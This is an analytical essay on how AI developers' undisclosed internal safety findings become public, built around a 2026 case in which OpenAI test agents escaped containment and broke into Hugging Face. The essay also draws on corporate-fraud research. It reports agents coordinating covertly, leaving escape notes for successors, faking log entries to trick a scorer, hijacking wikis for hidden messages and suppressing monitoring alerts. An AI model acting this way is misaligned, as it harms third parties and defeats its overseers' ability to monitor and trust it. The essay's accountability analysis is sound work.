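In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. One asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 of the 435 House members were behind the two letters, one to each company, so the first headline overstates who was asking. All 51 were in the minority, so they could ask for hearings but could not compel anyone to attend or punish a late or partial answer. Anthropic's answer left several questions open.

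*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a further letter, sent to Sam Altman in October, in which 20 House Democrats pressed OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired. They asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed. The letter is evidence of what the members had heard and what worried them, but it does not establish why OpenAI fired the researchers. That would require the personnel files and the messages between their managers.

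Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so they will choose the committee chairs from January 2027. In many House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena without a vote. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Starting an investigation is also easier than passing a law, because a new law would normally need President Trump's signature and a subpoena does not.

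Enforcing subpoenas may be harder. If an executive defies one, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring charges. A statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce subpoenas against private parties, as it did against Backpage. The House has no equivalent statute and has to authorise its own lawsuits, which can outlast a two-year Congress. House subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends, so a committee that starts late may have to begin again.

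A committee chair investigating whether a developer misled the public should request records before taking testimony. The most useful would be the risk assessment as it stood when the company published each system card, a list of who received that assessment, and a log of changes to tests and thresholds. An executive can testify that the company takes safety seriously, an opinion that is hard to disprove, but will have much more trouble explaining a dated test result that the system card left out.

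## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: which fact came out by which route

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The public learned what had happened in pieces over about two months, from Hugging Face, OpenAI, unnamed people familiar with the investigation, outside reviewers and independent researchers. Their accounts overlap enough for an investigator to establish, for most of the facts, both when someone at OpenAI knew and when the public found out.

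OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skill with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision, and switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet, but many of them found one another through an improvised message board on an internal software service and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

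### From Hugging Face's notice to the August reports

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the incident. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production systems, that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and that it had told law enforcement. These facts came from the victim's own notice rather than from a leak or a lawsuit. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to describe an attack on its own systems, and OpenAI could not withhold the evidence in Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events.

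According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

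The admission left much unexplained, and AI executives pressed for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Reuters then published a fuller account from unnamed people. *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, in Calcalist, relays their claim that OpenAI recognised its part only after reading Hugging Face's notice. They also said that earlier, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and monitoring systems had become disconnected in some tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

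A month later, OpenAI's own report supported most of the story's chronology. It gave the same dates for the break-in and for the weekend when staff noticed something wrong, and it described agents leaving notes for one another from May onwards. The claim about disconnected monitoring is weaker because it came from only one person. Readers can't check a denial that names no error, so it should carry little weight against several sources who agree.

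On 28 July the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said that an OpenAI agent had also hacked assets belonging to one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was intact, so calling Modal a second hacked company is an overstatement. OpenAI had named only Hugging Face in its admission a week earlier. In an update dated 28 July, it disclosed that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on four services during the incident, and for a few more in other tests.

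OpenAI staff revealed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents had been passing messages since May. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he had asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of what the agents did. The most damaging facts about OpenAI's staff came out on 26 August, when the company published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

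| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time | When and how the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training leave one another notes and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team saw examples of both in late May | Hints in late July from Reuters' unnamed sources; the notes on 5 August in OpenAI's talk; the team's observation on 26 August from OpenAI |
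| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue | 26 August, from OpenAI |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' heavy use knocks out the internal service, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | Incident responders, whose leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board | 26 August, from OpenAI |
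| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody recognised it until 20 July, by OpenAI's account | 16 July from Hugging Face, without OpenAI's name; 21 July from OpenAI |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents use accounts on other services | Nobody recognised it until the investigation, by OpenAI's account | 28 July, from Modal's technology chief and OpenAI |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Security staff, from 19 July | 5 August in OpenAI's talk; details on 26 August |
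| Late July | A search of older logs turns up other escapes | OpenAI staff and outside experts | 31 July, from Reuters' unnamed sources |

Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, so the incident became public three days after it ended. The warning signs from May and June existed only in OpenAI's records and did not become public for two to three months.

### What OpenAI missed, misjudged and left out

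OpenAI seems not to have noticed that its own models were behind the break-in. If it had known, it would have had little reason to ask Hugging Face on 17 July whether its data was safe. That message needs confirming, however, because Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. They may have meant communication about OpenAI's role in it. Hugging Face's copy of the message would show when it was sent and what it said.

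OpenAI staff had noticed signs of the problem earlier. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June the on-call staff correctly identified both the message board and the test behind it, but they misjudged the danger and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July a different alert led responders to the compromised service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know of the message board or see why it mattered, although the on-call staff had found it eight days earlier.

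If that is right, people inside the company had the information, but it never reached those who could have stopped the tests. That is a serious failure of safety management, as OpenAI admits. It isn't concealment, because the people with authority had never made an alarming assessment that they could have withheld from the public.

But OpenAI is the only source for this account of who knew what, and a company whose leaders had known would have reason to say the same. The account could be checked against the on-call messages of 27 June, the 5 July incident file with its list of recipients, and the 7 July approval to restart. The wording of the admission also varies: the technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says they "should have", which concedes fault.

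OpenAI's admission of 21 July is the best candidate for a gap between its internal record and its public claims. Whatever SB 53 required it to tell California, the company told the public that its models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service. It left out that its responders had found the same service under hostile control 16 days earlier. Anyone reading the statement would have thought that the models were the first to defeat these controls, and would have judged the company more harshly after learning otherwise. OpenAI already had an internal record of the 5 July incident when it made the statement. The omission is still partly excusable, because it is unproven whether the people who wrote and approved the statement knew of that incident, and because OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary and supplied the missing facts itself five weeks later.

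### What OpenAI had claimed about its safeguards

In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI made "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems at all levels". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared this assurance, and a similar one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, with the two companies' 2026 disclosures. The remarks are too vague, and were made three years too early, to contradict those disclosures. OpenAI could have made significant efforts in 2023 and still run a badly protected test in 2026.

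On 21 July 2026, the company wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". This accurately described how engineers had designed the environment, but it was already wrong about how well the isolation worked, since agents had reached the internet in May and responders had dealt with a takeover on 5 July.

The same statement described the break-in at Hugging Face, then said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had spotted the attack on Hugging Face. According to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. That activity played no part in the attack, and staff connected the two only with Hugging Face's help. The sentence is defensible word for word, because the team did find suspicious activity without outside help, but in context it credited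 OpenAI with a detection it had not made.

On 28 July OpenAI announced that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stressed that this model's later-stage training differed from Astra's. The July statement was literally true, but many readers would have assumed from it that no model related to Astra had done anything similar. Whether OpenAI knowingly left out the 19 July incident depends on when its investigators identified the second model.

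OpenAI disclosed from the start that its usual safeguards were off during the tests. In the week of the admission, it had published a separate post about safeguards for models that work for long periods. The post described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, an episode Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions. In August, OpenAI added that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the tests in this incident. An investigator could call this a contradiction only if OpenAI had earlier claimed that the monitors covered every internal test.

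OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring knowing exactly what these agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

The statement of 21 July was also wrong about motive. OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the answers to the exercises. The outside reviewers later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. This looks like an honest early mistake, since OpenAI corrected it after more analysis and the reviewers' understanding also changed as they saw more data.

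The founder of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this. An investigator should request any rating the company gave the internal model before the July tests.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR, the evaluator that had already reviewed several companies' risk reports, to examine the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

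These three people did the review on OpenAI's premises in six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The company chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. This period is sensible for a study of the attack, but it excludes late May.

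The limits on subject matter were more important than the dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. The METR review therefore gives no independent support to OpenAI's account of who saw the warning signs.

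The reviewers received most of the transcripts only on their third visit. On the first two, they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates of the first set. Until then, the reviewers had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was part of the name of the agent that assigned much of the work. Without the third visit, their published account would have relied on roughly a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw.

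The reviewers could not run the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the reviewers from repeating the test under different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour.

The reviewers also had too much to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each of the 1,300 or so transcripts had contained only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years. So the reviewers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. Its mistakes included overlooking a large amount of data when drafting one chart and failing to make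 clear that an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught them.

Investigators of AI incidents have to ask whether the system under investigation could have altered the evidence, a problem that tobacco researchers never faced. In this incident, some agents had worked out how to fake entries in the logs of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained fake entries. Those the reviewers found were easy to recognise and were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer. Later, agents gained so much control over OpenAI's systems that the reviewers could not rule out that they had changed the message board's records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

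OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. The private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one. It also removed some details about how the main model was trained. The reviewers stated that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with bringing in respected outside reviewers but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accepted that some of the limits could have legitimate reasons. OpenAI did fairly well on access, since it supplied more data when the reviewers asked and placed few restrictions on their conversations with its researchers. The criticism is much harder to answer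 on scope, because no independent person examined how the company had handled its own warnings.

### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it. It then published facts that no outsider could have found, including the late May sightings and the 27 June decision to let the test run. It also reported that some models had been rewarded during training after getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it again, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Few companies volunteer evidence that their own methods helped cause an accident. OpenAI also gave the reviewers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which they called an excellent precedent, and an expert told Scientific American that some other companies might have been less forthcoming.

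Outside pressure also played a part. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so it might have identified the source without an admission from OpenAI. About two days before the August reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. The company could expect somebody to read its records from May and June eventually, and publishing first let it describe the events in its own words. The facts are just as useful, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would disclose if nobody else knew about an incident.

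Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The METR review partly fills this gap, reporting that the instructions told each agent to solve its exercise in one specified way and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini also found that the technical report included less direct evidence, such as the agents' messages, than Hugging Face's own account. OpenAI's summary does quote many of those messages, so a reader needs both documents.

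### Other incidents that came to light

OpenAI widened its search in late July. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported this for Reuters in *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment*, before the company had announced any results. InternetUA's *OpenAI виявили нові випадки виходу ШІ-агентів з-під контролю* (2026) summarises their story, which drew on three people familiar with the inquiry. One of them said the newly found escapes were limited and that there was no evidence of agents leaving OpenAI's network.

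That reassurance is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published. Three days earlier, it had acknowledged that models had used a few outside accounts in other tests. In August, it disclosed that agents in an unrelated training task had used other people's exposed login details on Hugging Face's site in May, although it found no link to the July attack. The source may have meant only the latest discoveries.

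Anthropic found that its own models had been involved in break-ins at three other companies since April. Some of these had therefore gone unrecognised for up to three months, longer than OpenAI took to recognise the attack on Hugging Face. The count of three comes from Anthropic's own review, and Rep. Casar's office later questioned the review's scope. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the two developers' incidents together.

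In September the information came from outside OpenAI again, when researchers reported that the company's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages while cheating on tests. On 10 September, Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported that the researchers had found at least ten more sites. OpenAI's August summary had described agents hiding messages in web addresses, but the only example it gave was one it called hypothetical. The researchers' finding does not contradict OpenAI's July statement that it had seen nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, because hijacking a wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's production systems. It does raise the question of whether OpenAI already knew about these sites in August. OpenAI's records of the agents' internet traffic might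 show whether it did.

Six days later OpenAI itself disclosed six more incidents, along with a new framework for reporting them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) describes how internal models in these cases concealed errors, made up information, used tools without permission or tried to get around restrictions. Such behaviour may leave no trace outside the company, so the public depends on the developer to notice and report it.

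METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count is not a way to rank the companies by safety, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will have more recorded incidents than one that never searches them.

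## How often and how quickly these routes work

No study appears to have measured how often companies' internal risk assessments contradict their public safety claims. The closest evidence comes from research on corporate fraud, where insiders also know a public statement is misleading and outsiders have to discover this.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with several special types. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find who had set events in motion. Often it was not the person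 the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
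|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Weighting cases by the resulting fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24%, probably because journalists gain most from exposing the biggest frauds. Some articles quote slightly different percentages because they use an early draft, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) put employees at 19% and auditors at 14%.

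The study counts who raised the alarm, not who obtained the documents, so law firms' 3% share understates how useful lawsuits are. Minnesota's tobacco suit, for example, came after a leak but produced far more documents than the leak did. The employees' share is probably too low, because a reporter or short seller may have acted on an undisclosed tip from an employee. That share also combines leaks with protected reports, so the study can't show which works better.

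A newer survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a different kind of fraud, in which people defraud the organisations they work for. It analyses 2,402 cases in 143 countries. According to Professional Security (2026), 43% of these frauds came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud still lasted 12 months, even though the employer was the victim and wanted to catch it. A company that is misleading the public doesn't want to be caught, so its secret is likely to last longer.

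### Whether rewards bring better reports

The US False Claims Act lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 17 health care cases, seven of them exposed by employees, so a different outcome in two or three cases would have changed the result considerably.

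More reports are useful only if they are well founded. The 2007 draft concluded that rewards had helped to uncover fraud against the government without increasing frivolous suits, and suggested offering them for corporate fraud in general. This is weaker support for rewarding reports about AI safety than reports about financial fraud, because a share of the money recovered is worth nothing when a dangerous test result has not yet caused any losses.

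Legal protection had less visible effect. The researchers found no evidence that the safeguards in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to come forward, though their data ended only two years later. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure covers only people who decided that speaking was worth the risk. Colleagues who expected worse treatment presumably kept quiet, so the usual consequences of reporting would be worse than the study could observe.

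### How much fraud stays hidden

Counting exposed frauds doesn't show how many remain secret. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, journalists, investors and short sellers searched the clients for similar fraud. The paper compares these clients with other companies, which came under less suspicion. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, so that the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred it.

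The rate of exposed fraud in any group equals the true rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny found every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then:

Chance of detection in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, which faced extra scrutiny. The normal chance of detection would be one in three if that scrutiny had found every fraud at the former Andersen clients, but about 27% if it had found only 80% of them. Any frauds it missed would therefore make the true chance lower than the one-in-three estimate.

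The researchers' estimates of the likelihood that fraud is detected ranged from 0.29, using fraud that auditors detected, to 0.52, using cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. Their best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and two-thirds of that fraud goes undetected.

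The estimate would be too pessimistic if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. The study compared the groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Other research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but repeating the comparison for Texas alone gave the same result. Lawyers may also have been more willing to sue former Andersen clients on weak evidence, which would make the estimate too pessimistic as well. Nearly all such cases settle, so the study counts alleged frauds and can't establish that anyone intended to deceive.

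The one-third figure does not directly apply to gaps in safety claims. Listed companies have auditors, analysts and short sellers who are paid to study their accounts. A private AI developer has fewer people looking for misstatements, and no short seller profits from finding a missing test result. But reporters now follow these developers more closely than they follow most large companies. Nobody has the data to say whether the detection rate for AI safety gaps is lower or higher than a third.

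### From internal record to publication

It is easier to measure how long a gap stayed hidden than how often gaps are revealed, but the length depends heavily on the starting date. In the table, each delay runs from an early internal record to the date the public learned its substance.

| Case | Internal record | Publication | Delay | Delay from another starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1963, a memo calling nicotine addictive | May 1994, the leak | About 31 years | About 41 years from a Reynolds scientist's 1953 survey of cancer research |
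| JPMorgan | 27 January 2012, risk figures from the old and new models | 10 May 2012, the restated figure | 104 days | 27 days from the earnings call of 13 April |
| Sovaldi | About April 2013, when work on the price began | December 2015, the Senate report | About 32 months | About 24 months from the drug's launch |
| Silicon Valley Bank | End of 2021, a supervisor's record that the bank had broken its own risk limit | 28 April 2023, the Federal Reserve's review | About 16 months | About 12 months from the changed assumption of April 2022 |
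| Hugging Face incident | About 26 May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents break the rules | 26 August 2026, OpenAI's technical report | 92 days | 60 days from the alert of 27 June |

The range for Silicon Valley Bank is wider than the table shows. The Federal Reserve's review also mentions that the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, and the delay would be more than five years if counted from then.

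The Hugging Face case has the most possible starting dates. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service. Counting from then gives 110 days, but OpenAI identified that date in a later investigation, and a logged event doesn't show that the company knew about it at the time. Counting from 20 July, when staff connected their models with the break-in, gives one day. The dates therefore support both a critic who says OpenAI took three months to come clean, counting from the first warning sign, and a defender who says it took a day, counting from when OpenAI recognised the attack.

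An earlier date may replace all of these. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails, seen by its reporters, in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees wrote "months before" the models went rogue. If that means at least two months before 11 July, more than four and a half months passed before the story appeared on 29 September. The emails would be better evidence of what executives knew than the May sighting, which may never have gone beyond one team. They are also broader, because they raise a concern about monitoring rather than report that an agent has escaped.

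The delay should be measured from when the internal assessment and the conflicting public statement both exist, and none of these starting dates quite fits. By that measure, the delay was 27 days for JPMorgan, from the earnings call to the restatement, and 36 days for OpenAI, from the incomplete statement of 21 July to the technical report. For the cigarette makers, a reasonable starting date is 1964, when the Surgeon General's committee reported without the nicotine research that Brown and Williamson had withheld, and the delay is still 30 years.

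The end date also depends on which disclosure is counted. The Surgeon General announced in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, and a memo leaked in 1994 revealed that a company had privately agreed 31 years earlier, in 1963. Similarly, JPMorgan restated its risk figure in May 2012, but the emails behind the change reached the public mainly through the Senate report of March 2013. To show harm to consumers, an investigator should measure the time until people learned of the danger, and to show concealment, the time until they learned what the company had known.

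The cases suggest that how quickly a gap is revealed depends less on the legal route than on whether something happens that outsiders can see. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in on its own servers, and JPMorgan's losses were growing too fast to leave out of its next accounts. Lung cancer, by contrast, developed over decades, and no single death was evidence that an internal memo existed. Five cases are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways.

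Short delays in recent cases don't show that companies now admit these gaps sooner, because a gap that opened in 2024 can't yet have taken thirty years to surface. Suppose half of all gaps surface after six months and half after twenty years. Two years after a group of gaps opened, every known one would have taken six months to surface, although the average for the whole group would be more than ten years.

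### What followed publication

Penalties and new laws often follow an exposure even when the documents did not cause them. The underlying event may have been enough to prompt them, or the change may already have been under way. Timing can rule out some causal claims, and the best evidence that the documents had an effect is a decision-maker citing them.

Tobacco has the best evidence of this kind. In the findings of the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, Congress cited Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling, which she had based largely on the companies' files. The link from documents to court findings to statute is unusually clear, though the law came 15 years after the leak. The documents' effect on settlements is harder to determine. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after four decades of paying smokers almost nothing.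 The leaked papers and the discovery that followed surely weakened the companies' position. But Mississippi, Florida and Texas had settled before the 39,000 withheld documents came out in April 1998, so those documents can't explain the first settlements.

Evidence that the documents reduced smoking is weaker still. The share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about 25% in the mid-1990s. The companies then raised prices by about 45 cents a pack to pay for the 1998 settlement, and higher prices reduce smoking even among people who know nothing about the documents. If the documents helped produce the settlement, they contributed indirectly to the later decline in smoking.

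JPMorgan paid more than $1 billion in fines and settlements. Regulators had begun investigating when the bank announced the loss in May 2012, ten months before the Senate published its exhibits. Internal records were central to their cases, but the regulators had obtained those records themselves, so publication probably added little. The affair may also have influenced the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. Congress had already passed the rule in 2010, but regulators were still writing the details. The final version of December 2013 required banks to tie each hedge to specific, identifiable risks, and the Treasury secretary mentioned the London Whale when he welcomed it.

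The Sovaldi report led to no penalty, because Gilead had broken no law by charging a high price. Discounts of about 40% came before the report, as did a federal warning in November 2015 that states' restrictions on hepatitis C drugs might be illegal. In 2022 Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate some drug prices, eight months after the House committee published its own much larger inquiry. Democrats had been proposing such negotiation for years, so the inquiry gave them material for an argument they were already making. It may have helped win votes, but there is no record of it changing any.

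The supervisors' findings came out after Silicon Valley Bank had failed, so they could influence only later events, such as the suit the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation brought in January 2025 against 17 of the bank's former executives and directors. As the bank's receiver, the corporation would have had the files even if the findings had not been published.

The consequences for OpenAI are still unfolding. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some model work and delayed the release of Astra by the time it published its technical report. The break-in must have prompted those steps. OpenAI has since set up a framework for disclosing incidents, and its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* carries updates from July to September. Both are real changes in behaviour, and OpenAI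 presents them as a response to the incident.

Fifteen states also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced the demand in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although the model was for internal use only. On 16 November California sued the company for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

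California's suit against OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and those signs became public mainly through OpenAI's own report. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Without these disclosures, the state might well have sued over the break-in alone, but it would have had less to say about what OpenAI knew beforehand.

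California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the dispute. If the state is right, then four months after the attack the public had learned more from OpenAI's voluntary report than the government had from its subpoenas.

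California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, along with court-ordered changes and repayment of money. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could produce a far larger penalty, but the court-ordered changes could matter more than a penalty of either size.

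Insiders may face consequences before the company does. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former OpenAI employees published a letter in October answering allegations about their dismissal. Some of the dismissed safety staff had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI gave its own account in an internal memo and a public statement. The timing alone doesn't establish retaliation, but colleagues deciding whether to report a problem will have noticed it.

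### Why known cases can't show how common gaps are

All of these cases are known because somebody exposed them. Dyck and colleagues point out that a sample like this misses frauds that nobody catches and frauds that a company stops early enough that the public never hears of them. It also misses frauds that the fear of exposure prevented. Any collection of gaps between internal assessments and public claims misses the same three groups.

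The known cases also leave out most companies that told the truth, because people rarely leak memos that match a company's public statements and lawyers rarely enter harmless files as exhibits. Suppose that companies make 1,000 public statements about serious risks, that 50 of them conceal a gap, and that one in three of those gaps becomes public. The public would learn of about 17 gaps. It would learn of the same number if 200 statements concealed a gap and only one in twelve became public. Seventeen known gaps are therefore equally consistent with 95% of the statements being honest and with 80%.

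Investigations skew the sample further because they usually follow deaths, losses or break-ins. A company that understated a risk will usually escape notice if no harm results, while one that estimated the risk honestly will have its emails read if something goes wrong. Known cases therefore make gaps look more closely tied to disasters than they probably are. They also make internal warnings look more accurate than they were, because the alarmed memos that proved wrong stay in company files.

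In the months after the Hugging Face incident, AI developers came under sudden suspicion, searched their old logs and found incidents they had missed. This was a little like the Andersen experiment, but it can't yield a detection rate like the one for fraud, because the companies did most of the searching themselves and no comparable group of developers escaped the extra scrutiny. The searches also counted escapes and other misbehaviour by models, which are gaps only if the company knew of them and gave the public a different account.

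To estimate how common gaps are, a researcher would have to choose public statements, ideally at random, before knowing whether anything was wrong with them, and compare each with the internal record from the same date. Bank examiners have nearly the access this requires, but they choose banks based on risk. Until someone does this for AI developers, an investigator with strong proof of one gap can infer very little from it about the company's other statements.

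## Which disclosure rules the cases support for frontier AI

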